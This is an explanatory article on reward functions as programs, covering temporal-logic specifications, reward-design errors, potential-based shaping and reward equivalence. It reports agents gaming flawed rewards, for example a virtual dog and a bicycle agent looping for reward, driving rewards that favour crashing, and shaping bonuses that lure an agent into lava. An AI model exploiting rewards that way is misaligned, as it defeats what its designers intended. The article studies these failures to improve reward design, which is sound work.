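# Reward functions as programs: specification languages, their semantics and the cost to learning

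## In what sense is a reward function a program?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent (such as a robot controller, a game player or a language model that writes code) learns by trial and error which actions to take. The agent receives numbers called rewards, and a learning algorithm adjusts its behaviour to maximise their total. The rule that produces these numbers, called the reward function, is the usual way to set an agent a task. People mostly design one by choosing some numbers, looking at what the agent learns, and choosing again. Research dating back to the 1990s instead treats the reward function as software, to be written in a language with a defined syntax and meaning or generated automatically from a text in such a language.

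In one undisputed sense, a reward function is a program because somebody has to program it. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, point out that this is true even for a robot at work in the real world, since robots have no sense organ for reward. In a very literal case from the training of coding agents, Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, trained a language model on 1,700 programming tasks and computed its reward by running hidden tests on its finished work. The reward is the fraction of the requested checks that the work passes, or zero if the work breaks something that functioned before. For example, passing 3 of 12 requested checks gives a reward of 0.25, but passing all 12 while failing one of 100 tests of existing behaviour gives zero.

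In the broadest sense, any rule that a computer can evaluate is a program, including a hand-tuned table of numbers. A stronger claim, and the one worth discussing, is that rewards, or the texts from which people generate them, should have a semantics, which is a rule that assigns a meaning to every expression of the language they are written in. The semantics then determines whether two texts mean the same thing and whether a translation from one to the other is correct.

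### The learning problem

The standard model of an agent's surroundings is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and transition probabilities p(s′ | s, a), which give the chance of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s. "Markov" means that this chance depends only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. Textbooks usually also include the reward function r(s, a, s′) in the MDP. Here "environment" means the MDP without its reward, because the question is who supplies the reward and in what form.

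In an example from Toro Icarte and colleagues, a robot moves around an office floor divided into squares. The states are the squares, and the actions are steps north, south, east and west. Some squares have coffee, one is the office where somebody wants it, and others hold decorations that break if the robot steps on them. If the floor is slippery, the transition probabilities might include a one-in-twenty chance that a step north takes the robot east.

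A policy is a rule that chooses an action from the current state, or from the history so far. It may choose at random. Following a policy produces a run, one sequence of states and actions, and because the environment involves chance the same policy can produce many different runs. To compare policies one first needs a score for a run, and the usual one is the discounted return:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

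The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives after ten steps adds about 0.35 to the return, and one that arrives after twenty steps adds about 0.12. If γ is below 1, the sum stays finite even when a run never ends. For example, a reward of 1 at every step adds up to 1/(1 − γ). Discounting also favors collecting rewards sooner, whether or not the reward's designer intended this. An optimal policy is one with the highest average return over its runs.

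An optimal policy could be calculated if the transition probabilities were known, but in reinforcement learning they are not. The tutorial *Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes the learner as interacting with the environment through a simulator with two commands. "Reset" puts the agent in a starting state, and "step" takes an action and returns a next state drawn according to the hidden probabilities. The simulator may also be the physical robot. The learner has no better way to find the probabilities than to estimate them from repeated attempts. For example, if an action leads to a certain state in about half of many attempts, the learner can estimate that probability at one half.

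Many algorithms don't store such estimates. Q-learning, one of the oldest, keeps a table with an entry q(s, a) for each state s and action a, which approximates the return from taking a in s and acting optimally afterwards. After every step it moves the entry a little towards r + γ max q(s′, a′), the reward just received plus the discounted value of the highest-rated action in the new state. The table converges to the true values provided the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often. This guarantee no longer holds when a deep neural network replaces the table, as it must for large problems.

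### The office robot's task in English and in logic

The robot must fetch coffee, then reach the office, and never step on a decoration. Three propositions are enough to write this task formally: c (the robot is at the coffee), o (it is at the office) and d (it is on a decoration). A labelling function maps each state of the environment to the set of propositions true in it. *LTL and Beyond* (Camacho, Toro Icarte and colleagues, 2019) defines the function more generally, on a whole transition (s, a, s′), so that a label can also record an event such as a movement. On a grid, the labelling function is a lookup. If the state is a camera image, the labelling function needs a detector that finds decorations in pixels, and every formula about decorations then depends on that detector.

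Linear temporal logic, or LTL, is a language for properties of such sequences of labels. Amir Pnueli introduced it in 1977 for reasoning about computer programs. Besides the ordinary "not" (¬), "and" (∧) and "or", it has operators that refer to time:

- Always, written □. The formula □¬d is true of a run if d is false at every step.
- Eventually, written ◇. The formula ◇o is true of a run if o is true at some step.
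- Until, written U. The formula ¬d U c is true of a run if c is true at some step and d is false at every step before it.

"Until" is the basic operator of the three. "Eventually o" is the same as "true until o", and "always not d" is the same as "not eventually d". Unlike the English word, "until" requires that its second condition eventually hold, so a robot that avoids decorations forever but never finds coffee does not satisfy ¬d U c.

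The office task comes out as

¬d U (c ∧ (¬d U o)),

or in words: not d until (c and (not d until o)). The inner part, ¬d U o, describes the second leg, reaching the office without touching a decoration. The outer part requires the robot to arrive, again without touching a decoration, at a moment when it is at the coffee and the second leg lies ahead. A run with the labels nothing, c, nothing, o satisfies the formula. A run that visits the office first, then the coffee, and then wanders the corridors for good does not.

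The formula does not constrain the robot after it delivers the coffee, so the robot may break decorations on the way back. In Toro Icarte and colleagues' version this makes no difference, because the episode ends when the robot delivers the coffee or breaks a decoration. For a robot that stays in service, one might prefer □¬d ∧ ◇(c ∧ ◇o), which forbids breaking decorations at any time. The English sentence could mean either, so whoever writes the formula has to choose.

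LTL can express many of the tasks that reinforcement learning researchers already give agents. *Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL* (Littman, Topcu and colleagues, 2017) gives a short formula for each of a list of textbook problems. Driving an underpowered car to the top of a hill is ◇p, where p means being at the top. Balancing a pole on a cart is □¬q, where q means the pole has fallen. Swinging a pendulum up and holding it there is ◇□p, where p now means the pendulum is up and ◇□ means that p is always true from some moment on.

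A formula is either true or false of a run, so each run scores 1 or 0, and a policy's score is the probability that its runs satisfy the formula. Suppose a short route past a decoration fails one time in twenty because of the slippery floor, and a long detour never fails. The short route scores 0.95 and the detour scores 1, however long it takes.

### Interpreter and compiler

Two analogies with ordinary programming run through this literature, and they put the reward function in different places.

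Littman and colleagues compare learning to the interpretation of a program. The reward function is the program, the environment is the input, the policy is the output, and reinforcement learning is the interpreter. They want the same program to work on all possible inputs, as a sorting routine works on any list. A reward function for fetching coffee, for example, should not need new numbers when the furniture moves. They think numerical rewards usually fail this test, because the right values depend on the environment. They therefore argue that rewards, though excellent for controlling an agent, are a poor language for stating, independently of the environment, what the agent should do. They propose a variant of LTL as an intermediate language between the wanted behaviour and the reward.

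Jothimurugan, Alur and Bastani (2019), in *A Composable Specification Language for Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, compare their tool, SPECTRL, to a compiler, which turns source code into machine code. Here the source code is a specification, a statement of what counts as doing the task. In their notation the office task would be roughly "achieve (reach coffee; reach office) ensuring (avoid decorations)". SPECTRL translates the specification into a reward function, along with some extra memory that records which subtasks are complete, and a standard learning algorithm then produces the policy. The reward is therefore an intermediate product that no person needs to write. The translation needs to preserve meaning: a policy that is best for the generated reward should also be best for the specification.

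| | Interpreter (Littman and colleagues) | Compiler (Jothimurugan and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| What a person writes | The reward function | A specification |
| Place of the reward | The program | An intermediate product |
| Place of learning | Runs the program on an environment | Last stage of compilation |
| Place of the policy | Output | Compiled result |
| Requirement | One program works in every environment | The result means what the source meant |

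These requirements are separate. Someone could study one office's floor plan and work out numbers that reward exactly the right behaviour there. The translation would be faithful for that office but might be wrong for the next.

Both comparisons are imperfect for the same two reasons. First, an ordinary interpreter can read its input, whereas the learner has only samples from the environment. Second, a compiler is deterministic and people expect it to be right every time, whereas the learner is a statistical procedure. Even good theoretical guarantees ensure only that its policy is within a chosen error of the best, with a chosen confidence. Jothimurugan and colleagues report that the policies from SPECTRL completed each of their benchmark tasks at least 97% of the time, which is a strong result for a learned controller but would be unacceptable for a C compiler.

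How much errors in the estimated probabilities matter depends on the specification language. With discounted rewards, a small error changes a policy's value only slightly, so an approximately correct model of the environment is enough. With LTL, a small error can change the value a lot, and Littman and colleagues give a case in which no finite number of samples fixed in advance is sure to be enough.

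Still, the analogies make it possible to locate a fault. If the robot breaks a vase, the specification may have permitted it, the translation into rewards may have distorted the specification, or the learner may not yet have found a good policy. A table of hand-tuned numbers has no specification to check it against, and the usual response is to change the numbers and train again.

### Stating the task and guiding the learner

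Programmers expect two programs with the same meaning to give the same output, even if one is slower. But Jothimurugan and colleagues observe that reward functions encoding the same task can differ greatly in whether the learning algorithm converges. With a limited number of attempts, the reward that is slower to learn from may yield a bad policy.

A reward usually serves two purposes at once. In their 2025 tutorial, Jothimurugan and colleagues call these task specification, which is what the agent should accomplish, and reward shaping, which is the choice of rewards that help it learn. A reward of 1 for a clean delivery and 0 otherwise specifies the office robot's task well but gives it little guidance. A robot that starts out moving at random may go a very long time without delivering anything, and until it does, every run earns 0. A bonus for picking up the coffee would help the robot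 learn, but it would not be part of the task specification.

Mehta and colleagues quantify this problem. Their algorithm has a model attempt each programming task eight times and learns from differences in reward among the attempts. If the reward is pass or fail and the model has a 10% chance of passing, all eight attempts get the same reward 43% of the time, and the algorithm learns nothing from them. If the chance is 5%, this happens 66% of the time. Partial credit breaks many of these ties.

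Partial credit can also change the task. Suppose one policy always passes 11 of the 12 requested checks, while another passes all 12 in nine attempts out of ten and none in the tenth. Partial credit gives the first policy about 0.92 on average and the second 0.90, but anyone who needs all 12 checks to pass would prefer the second.

The distinction is older than most of the specification languages. In *Strong Mitigation*, Bratman, Singh and colleagues (2012) separate the designer's objective reward, which evaluates behaviour, from the reward built into the agent, which guides it. They see no reason why the two should be equal, because a different guiding reward can help a limited agent do better by the designer's own measure. For example, a planner that looks only five moves ahead has no basis for choosing between its moves when the coffee is twelve squares away. For an agent without such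 limits, no guiding reward works better than the objective reward.

*Tiered Reward* (2022) lists interpretability and learning speed among the merits of a reward function, but gives higher priority to a guarantee that the agent adopts a desired policy. That guarantee applies to an agent that fully maximises the reward, so it is of little help to the short-sighted planner.

In the compiler picture, different parties can do the two jobs. The user of SPECTRL writes only the task, and the tool adds partial credit for progress within a subtask and for the number of subtasks completed. Jothimurugan and colleagues prove that this added credit leaves the best policy unchanged in deterministic environments. For environments with randomness, such as an office with a slippery floor, they report experiments but no proof.

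## What goes wrong when a task is written directly as numbers?

A person might pick a reward for each kind of event, such as 1 for reaching the goal and −0.5 for bumping into a wall. Each value can look sensible by itself even when the wrong behaviour has the largest discounted sum of rewards.

### The slip example

Littman and colleagues describe an agent that makes a single decision. Its task is to maximise the probability of reaching a goal without ever entering a bad state, such as a collision with a wall or a table. Action a₁ takes the agent through one bad state, b₁, and then to the goal. Action a₂ leads through a harmless state to the goal with probability 1 − p, but with probability p the agent slips into another bad state, b₂, and stays there forever. Since a₁ succeeds with probability 0 and a₂ with probability 1 − p, a₂ is the right choice unless a slip is certain.

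Now write the task as numbers: a reward of 1 for the goal, −r for every step in a bad state, and a discount factor of 0.8. The agent can enter a bad state after one step and the goal after two, so

return of a₁ = 0.64 − 0.8r.

With a₂, the goal contributes 0.64 with probability 1 − p. After a slip the agent pays r at every step for ever, which adds up to r(0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512 + …) = 4r. Therefore

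average return of a₂ = 0.64(1 − p) − 4pr,

and a₂ comes out ahead only if

r(0.8 − 4p) > 0.64p.

The penalty r must exceed 0.16 at p = 0.1 and 3 at p = 0.19. Once p reaches 0.2, the bracket is zero or negative, so no positive penalty works.

| Penalty r | Return of a₁ | Return of a₂ if p = 0.1 | Return of a₂ if p = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| 0.2 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.21 |
| 1 | −0.16 | 0.18 | −0.75 |
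| 10 | −7.36 | −3.42 | −11.55 |

At p = 0.3, the natural fix for an agent that keeps hitting things, raising the penalty, makes matters worse because a₁'s lead grows with r. The inequality holds there only for negative penalties, which means the designer would have to give the agent a reward of more than 0.48 for each step in a bad state. The agent would then choose a₂ partly because slipping brings so much reward.

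The reward r multiplies the expected discounted number of steps in bad states, which is 0.8 for a₁ and 4p for a₂. But the task concerns the probability of entering a bad state at all, which is 1 for a₁ and p for a₂. When p is above 0.2, these two quantities rank the actions in opposite orders. This happens because a sum of penalties counts every visit, while visits after the first make no difference to whether the agent meets the "never once" requirement.

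The designer can also get the discount factor wrong. By the same algebra, the breaking point for a general γ is p = 1 − γ, so with the common value γ = 0.99, a slip probability of 1% is already too high. Lowering γ to 0.5 makes the example work at p = 0.3, provided r is above 0.375, but the designer has to know the slip probability to see that this change is needed.

Littman and colleagues overstate their result when they conclude that no reward function gives the right incentives here, because their derivation assumes the same penalty in both bad states. A reward of −1 in b₁ and 0 in b₂ makes a₂ the best action for every p below 1. However, those values suit only the layout of this environment and would be absurd in one where b₂ was avoidable. The example is therefore better evidence for their broader thesis, that reward values have to change with the environment, than for an impossibility,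 although for some tasks no reward that depends only on the current transition works.

Littman and colleagues solve this by adding one bit of memory, which records whether the agent has entered a bad state. If the goal gives a reward only while that bit is clear, a₁ receives no reward and a₂ receives some for every p below 1. They write at one point that their logical formula for the task selects a₁, but this must be an error, since by their own analysis a₁ never satisfies the formula.

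### Teaching a virtual dog

Littman and colleagues admit that the slip example is a bit contrived, but they report the same problem in larger, more natural environments. A more ordinary mistake is to reward an agent for every step in the right direction.

*People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment built around this mistake. Online participants taught a virtual dog to follow a path into a house without entering the garden. The dog started at the bottom left of a nine-tile grid. The path ran up the left side and along the top to the house, and the garden filled the other four tiles. After each move, the participant chose a response on a scale from a mild electric shock (−1) through scolding, doing nothing and praise to a few treats (+1).

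In the first experiment, 39 people gave feedback on 24 separate moves, covering every move a dog could make in the yard. Thirty-six of them gave feedback containing a positive cycle, a loop that returns the dog to its starting point with a net gain. One such loop goes up the path and back through the garden, and it earned the dog +1.20 on average despite the punishments on the way. Sixteen people fell into a group that rewarded almost any step onto the path, even one leading away from the house. In a repeat with 80 people, 55 gave feedback containing a positive cycle that stayed on the path.

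Such feedback makes endless pacing the best policy for a reward maximiser. Suppose every step on the path earns praise worth 0.5, and entering the house earns treats worth 1 and ends the day. With γ = 0.9, walking straight home is worth 0.5 + 0.45 + 0.405 + 0.729, or about 2.1, while pacing for ever is worth 5. A teacher can prevent this by rewarding only entry to the house, or by punishing backward steps enough to cancel the gain.

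Unprompted, few people give a pattern of feedback that suits a reward maximiser. In *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, an earlier report of the first experiment, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015) found only one participant out of 39 who did. Practice helped somewhat. When a dog appeared to learn and then performed perfectly for seven days, people gradually cut their rewards, and the net value of the six-step loop was no longer clearly above zero, though they still rewarded the intermediate steps.

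The last set of experiments used dogs that actually learned from the feedback, with 180 participants in each of three versions (one version replaced the dog with a child). Some of the learning algorithms maximised reward, while others treated the feedback as evidence about which behaviour the teacher had in mind. Participants managed to keep both kinds of learner on the path, but were much more successful at getting the second kind into the house. In the first version, they failed to teach the complete task to any of the reward maximisers, which exploited the path rewards instead. The participants did not respond by lowering those rewards. Simulated teachers succeeded with every algorithm when they gave a large reward for arrival and punished steps backward or into the garden.

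Ho and colleagues conclude that people use rewards to communicate. A participant who gave +0.5 meant "that was correct", but the algorithm was built to collect as much reward as possible. In programming terms, the author and the interpreter attached different meanings to the same text. However, the participants were amateurs responding to one move at a time, which is harder than writing a whole reward function at a desk.

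### How experts write rewards

Experts have much the same habit. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) asked 30 reinforcement learning practitioners to train the best agent they could in a small grid world called Hungry Thirsty. Food is in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it is not thirsty, and at each step it becomes thirsty with probability 0.1. Its score is the number of steps, out of 200, on which it is not hungry. The reward function is four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. One correct answer is to copy the score, giving 1 whenever the agent is not hungry and 0 otherwise.

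Even so, 53% of the experts submitted rewards that failed to encode the task, so an agent that maximised them perfectly would still do the wrong thing. *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems* (2024), a set of lecture slides by Knox, a co-author of the study, adds that 83% ranked the four situations by how desirable they seemed, then assigned numbers in that order. One participant gave 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and −1 for being both.

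These numbers rank the situations reasonably but make a poor reward function. Suppose the food is 15 steps from the water, as in the harder of the study's two layouts. Even if the agent is lucky and reaches the food without getting thirsty, it gains about 4.5 on the way there and about 9 while eating, then loses about 15 on the way back, when it is hungry and thirsty, for a net loss. An agent that stays at the water and keeps drinking gains 0.3 on roughly nine steps in ten and loses 1 on the rest, so its total reward grows steadily even though it never eats.

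Nearly everyone designs reward functions by trial and error, which ought to catch such faults. In a separate survey, 22 of 24 experts (92%) said they had designed their latest one that way. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that this is slow, because each revision means training an agent to convergence. It also tests the reward only in combination with one learning algorithm and its settings. Booth and colleagues compared thousands of reward functions in Hungry Thirsty and found that the ranking under one combination did little to predict the ranking under another. Of the experts, 68% overfitted their rewards to their chosen setup, much like writing a program that works only with one version of one interpreter. One of them tried a reward that averages a score of 138,092 with the standard algorithm DDQN, then discarded it for one that averages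 1,031 with the same algorithm.

Hungry Thirsty is a toy problem, but reward functions in published research on self-driving cars have similar faults. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) collects 19 papers that used reinforcement learning for driving and examines ten in detail, mostly through correspondence with their authors. For nine of the ten, Knox and colleagues could compare the undiscounted return of a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with that of a car that stays parked. Seven of the nine reward functions give the crash the higher return, though one of the seven was for a racing game, where crashes matter less. In the slides' example, the car that crashes gets +1 for each of four stretches of progress and −1 for the crash, a total of 3, while the parked car gets 0.

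The other two are also lenient. One gives a reward of 1 for crossing an intersection and −10 for a collision, with a small penalty for each step. Without that penalty, driving has a positive expected reward whenever the chance of a collision is below one in eleven. By a rough estimate, driving would be worthwhile under the strictest of the nine even for a car that crashes about 2,000 times as often as a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17.

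Small crash penalties have a practical justification. If the penalty is large, a learner that drives badly at first may correctly learn not to drive, and so never improve. Knox and colleagues reply that the risk a society accepts is part of the task and shouldn't depend on the driver's current skill. They suggest setting the true penalty first, then training with a smaller one that rises to the true value as the driving improves.

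Many of the papers mix the task with advice about how to do it, as these penalties do. At least 13 of the 19 reward some heuristic, such as staying near the centre of the lane or not changing lanes. A penalty for changing lanes also discourages moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. Eight of the 13 were examined in detail, and none separated the advice from the task. All eight research teams that described their design process had used trial and error. Only one of the ten papers gave the reward function, discount factor, termination conditions and length of a time step in full, so readers could not have reconstructed the task from the other nine. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also complains that driving research neglects reward design, and adds that a suitable reward varies with the region, the weather and the kind of road.

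### Checking the numbers

Comparing the parked car with the crash requires no training, only two imagined runs and some addition. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) turns this kind of check into a score. For as many pairs of runs, or of gambles over runs, as they like, a person says which option is better. The program ranks the two options in each pair by their average return. If there are no ties, the score is the number of pairs on which the rankings agree minus the number on which they disagree, divided by the total number of pairs, so it ranges from −1 to 1.

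Suppose a successful drive has a return of 10, a parked car 0 and a crash −50. A drive with a 10% chance of crashing and a 90% chance of success has an average return of 4, so the reward ranks it above staying parked. Someone who would rather stay parked than take that risk still agrees with the reward on five of the six pairs that these four options form. Subtracting the one disagreement from the five agreements and dividing by six gives a score of 4/6, or about 0.67. The score gives every pair the same weight, even though the pair they disagree on is the important one.

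In a study of 11 practitioners, again in Hungry Thirsty, participants picked reward functions that led to good policies 41% more often when they had access to this score. Nine of the 11 preferred having it. The sample was small, and choosing between reward functions is easier than writing one.

Another approach is to teach people to give better rewards. *Training People to Reward Robots* (2025) describes lessons that show a learner's reward on screen beside the ideal one, with exercises that change one factor at a time. In the paper's robot task, the correct reward depends on the distance to the target and the size of the movement but, counterintuitively, not on the movement's direction.

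### What numbers are good at

Numerical rewards still suit some tasks. Littman and colleagues themselves say that rewards work best when everything that matters has a common unit, such as time, money or energy. Knox similarly advises choosing rewards whose sum has a plain meaning. Without discounting, a reward of −1 per step until the goal makes the return minus the time taken, so maximising the average return minimises the average time. A reward of 1 for winning a game and 0 for everything else makes the average return the probability of winning.

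In the slip example, preferring a₁ at p = 0.3 is sensible if the bad state is, say, a jammed machine that costs money for every minute it stays jammed, since a long jam is then worse than a short one. The numbers are wrong only for a task in which visits to the bad state after the first don't matter.

Numbers can also express trade-offs that a yes-or-no formula can't. The office robot's formula always ranks the safe detour above the short route, which breaks a decoration one time in twenty. Suppose a decoration costs $20 and the detour wastes 50 cents of somebody's time. The short route then has an expected cost of $1, so the detour is better. If the decoration costs only $5, the expected cost is 25 cents, so the robot should take the short route.

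The formula "no collision until the car reaches its destination" has the same limitation. A parked car never satisfies it and scores 0, while a car that crashes on nine trips out of ten scores 0.1. The formula therefore ranks a car that usually crashes above one that stays parked, which is the same fault that Knox and colleagues found in the published rewards. It distinguishes only two outcomes, but the task needs at least three: arriving, staying put and crashing. If arriving scores 1, staying put scores 0 and crashing scores −N, driving scores better than staying put only when the risk of a crash is below 1/(N + 1). The designer can set N to match the risk people will tolerate.

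For driving, Knox and colleagues propose money as the common unit. Governments already put a price on small reductions in the risk of death, and the US Department of Transportation's figure for 2020 was $11.6 million per statistical life. Other outcomes are harder to price. If a car earns reward in proportion to its progress, a taxi that always stops halfway earns as much as one that completes half its trips and cancels the others, but Knox and colleagues would much prefer the second for their own commutes. The value of being dropped off halfway depends on why the passenger was travelling. Littman and colleagues doubt that anyone can put a meaningful dollar figure on a household robot scuffing a wall or dropping a clean fork, and a designer who makes one up soon has to go back to adjusting it by trial and error.

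## What does a reward function mean, and when do two of them say the same thing?

Programming-language researchers usually define the meaning of a program as something more abstract than its text, such as the function from its inputs to its outputs. Two sorting routines with the same function mean the same thing even if they share no line of code. To do this for rewards, one has to decide what counts as the output, and there are three natural candidates:

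- a value for each run, namely its return
- an ordering of policies, by average return
- a set of optimal policies

Given the environment, each item on the list determines the next, but not the other way round. Suppose a robot makes one decision, to enter room A, B or C, and consider four reward functions:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| R₁ | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| R₂ | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| R₃ | 3 | 1 | 0 |
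| R₄ | 3 | 0 | 2 |

All four have the same optimal policy, which is to enter A. R₁ and R₂ give runs different values but rank all policies the same way. R₃ ranks deterministic policies as R₁ does, but ranks some random policies differently. Tossing a coin between A and C earns 1.5 on average, which is worse than B under R₁ and better than B under R₃. R₄ reverses the order of B and C.

How a reward function ranks the policies below the best one matters when the best one is unavailable. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that learned R₄ when its user meant R₁. The agent behaves perfectly until someone locks room A, and then it goes to C, the room the user likes least. A learner that hasn't found the best policy is in a similar position, since it is choosing among the others.

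### The same numbers, added up differently

Each of the three meanings is incomplete until we specify how to add up the rewards. Suppose a robot has two options. It can deliver one parcel for a reward of 5 and then switch itself off, or it can spend one step walking to the mail room for no reward and then sort letters there forever for a reward of 1 per step.

| Way of adding up | Parcel | Letters | Better |
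|---|---|---|---|
| Discounted, γ = 0.8 | 5 | 4 | Parcel |
| Discounted, γ = 0.9 | 5 | 9 | Letters |
| Plain sum over 5 steps | 5 | 4 | Parcel |
| Plain sum over 10 steps | 5 | 9 | Letters |
| Limit average | 0 | 1 | Letters |

The discounted value of sorting letters is γ/(1 − γ), which exceeds 5 when γ exceeds 5/6. The limit average in the last row is the limit of the average reward per step over the first t steps as t grows. The parcel's reward of 5 is spread over more and more steps, so it contributes nothing to the limit. The same is true of rewards in any finite initial stretch, so a robot that idles for a million steps before it sorts its first letter still scores 1.

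*A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) treats the discount factor as part of the specification. A table of rewards without a discount factor is an incomplete program, which is why Knox and colleagues could not reconstruct the task from most of the driving papers they examined.

### Bonuses that leave the task alone

The people who taught the virtual dog rewarded steps in the right direction, which let it collect reward by walking in a loop. Researchers had already made the same mistake in the 1990s. Klassen (2016), in lecture slides on reward shaping, quotes Randløv and Alstrøm's account of an agent learning to ride a bicycle. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away, and it rode in circles around its starting point.

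Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, worked out which bonuses are safe. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which might be an estimate of how close the state is to the goal. A transition from s to s′ then earns, on top of its ordinary reward,

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

To see why this is safe, write out the discounted sum of these bonuses along a run s₀, s₁, s₂, …:

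[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels the −γΦ(s₁) from the second, γ²Φ(s₂) cancels in the same way, and so on. After T steps only γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) is left. If the potential is bounded and γ is below 1, the first of these terms shrinks to zero as the run continues, so that

shaped return = original return − Φ(s₀).

The agent does not choose its starting state, so shaping changes every policy's average return by the same amount. This preserves the differences in average return between policies, and therefore their ordering and the set of optimal policies. A policy that is nearly optimal for the shaped reward is also nearly optimal for the original.

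The proof doesn't use the transition probabilities or require a good potential. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) relies on the fact that a poor potential may slow learning but doesn't change the ordering of policies.

*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a loop can earn a bonus. If Φ is −10 everywhere and γ = 0.9, every step earns 0.9 × (−10) + 10 = 1, even if the robot stands still. Over an endless run, the discounted bonuses add up to 10 whichever policy the robot follows.

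Where episodes can end, the final state must have potential 0. In the same example, a robot that reaches the goal in one step then collects the whole 10 at once. If the designer leaves the goal's potential at −10, that robot collects only 1 while an idle robot still collects 10, so a goal worth 5 would not be worth reaching. Time limits cause a smaller error of the same kind. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026) considers navigation runs that stop after 324 steps. With γ = 0.99, the leftover term can be about 4% of the largest potential.

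That paper also shows that a safe bonus can mislead an agent while it is learning. Its grid contains lava, which ends the episode, and its potential is based on straight-line distance to the goal. Halfway to the goal, the best step forward earns a bonus of at most 0.12, while a step into the lava earns 0.5 because the potential jumps from a negative number to 0. Over a whole episode, dying and succeeding bring the same discounted bonus, so the task's own reward still determines which is better. But an agent that has not yet learned to look that far ahead responds mainly to the 0.5 bonus for stepping into the lava.

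Ng and colleagues also proved the converse, that without further assumptions about the environment, a bonus of any other form will make the wrong policy optimal in some environment. The result that bonuses of the permitted form are safe is older than their paper, since *Reward Shaping* (2023), a set of course notes, credits a similar theorem to Porteus in 1975.

*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) proved that a Q-learner that starts with the potentials added to its table makes the same updates as one that receives the bonuses. In programming terms, this kind of shaping gives the interpreter a hint about where to start without changing the program. The best hint would be the optimal value of each state, but a designer who already knew those values would have little need for training.

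### Which changes are harmless for which purpose

Multiplying all rewards by the same positive number also preserves the ordering of policies, since it multiplies every return by that number. Adding the same constant to all rewards preserves the ordering in runs that never end, where it amounts to shaping with a constant potential, but can change it when episodes can end early. If a robot gets −1 per step until it reaches the goal, adding 2 to every step makes each step worth +1, so the robot gets a higher return by taking longer to reach the goal.

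*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2022) identifies which changes to a reward function are harmless in a fixed environment, depending on what the function is used for. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani et al., 2023) gives the corresponding result for the ordering of policies.

| What has to stay the same | Harmless changes |
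|---|---|
| The return of every run | Shaping, if the potential is 0 in all starting states |
| Preferences between gambles over runs | Shaping, if the potential is equal in all starting states; positive scaling |
| The ordering of policies | Any shaping; positive scaling; redistribution |
| The set of optimal policies | All of these, and anything else that keeps the same actions best in each state |

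Redistribution means changing the rewards for the possible outcomes of an action while keeping their average. Suppose stepping past a decoration breaks it one time in twenty. A penalty of 20 for each breakage then averages 1 per attempt, the same as a flat penalty of 1 for every attempt. The two reward functions score individual runs differently, but every policy has the same average return under both.

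Whether damages and premium mean the same thing therefore depends on the use. They are interchangeable for training a robot in this office, but not for judging afterwards whether a particular trip went well. Skalse and colleagues suggest that when the learning algorithm may not find the best policy, it may be prudent to preserve the whole ordering of policies, even if the aim is to find the best one.

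### From one office to all offices

Now suppose a new floor polish raises the chance of a breakage to one in two. The damages then average 10 per attempt, while the premium is still 1. Two rewards that were equivalent on the old floor have different optimal routes on the new one.

The disagreement can be much larger. A third reward function gives about −12.2 for a clean step past the decoration and about 212.2 for breaking it. On the old floor its average is 0.95 × (−12.2) + 0.05 × 212.2, or about −1, which matches the other two. On the new floor its average is 100 per attempt. Skalse and colleagues prove that wherever the transition probabilities of two environments differ, a reward function can be equivalent to the true one in the first environment and have any average in the second. Their proof redistributes reward among the states an action can lead to, so it doesn't apply if the reward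 depends only on the current state and action.

Watching a trained agent may not reveal that two reward functions differ. Gleave and colleagues compare two, Path and Cliff, on a grid of nine squares. If moves always succeed, both lead the agent along the middle row. If the agent often slips, the best policy for Cliff is to take the top row instead, accepting a penalty of 1 to stay away from a drop with a penalty of 4.

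They therefore call two reward functions equivalent only if

R_B(s, a, s′) = λR_A(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

for some positive number λ and some bounded potential Φ. Rewards related in this way have the same optimal policies whatever the transition probabilities and the starting state, as long as the states, the actions and γ stay the same.

This is closer to what programmers mean by equivalence, since two routines can agree on one input and still be different programs. Alur and colleagues likewise require a translation between specifications to be correct for all transition probabilities, because the translator has to work without them. The drawback of the strict definition is that it separates the damages from the premium even for a robot that will only ever operate on the old floor.

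### How far apart are two reward functions?

A reward function that a person wrote or an algorithm learned will rarely be exactly equivalent to the intended one, so it would help to measure how far off it is. Gleave and colleagues propose a distance called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), which requires no training. It first replaces each reward function R with a standard version,

C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + average of [γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)],

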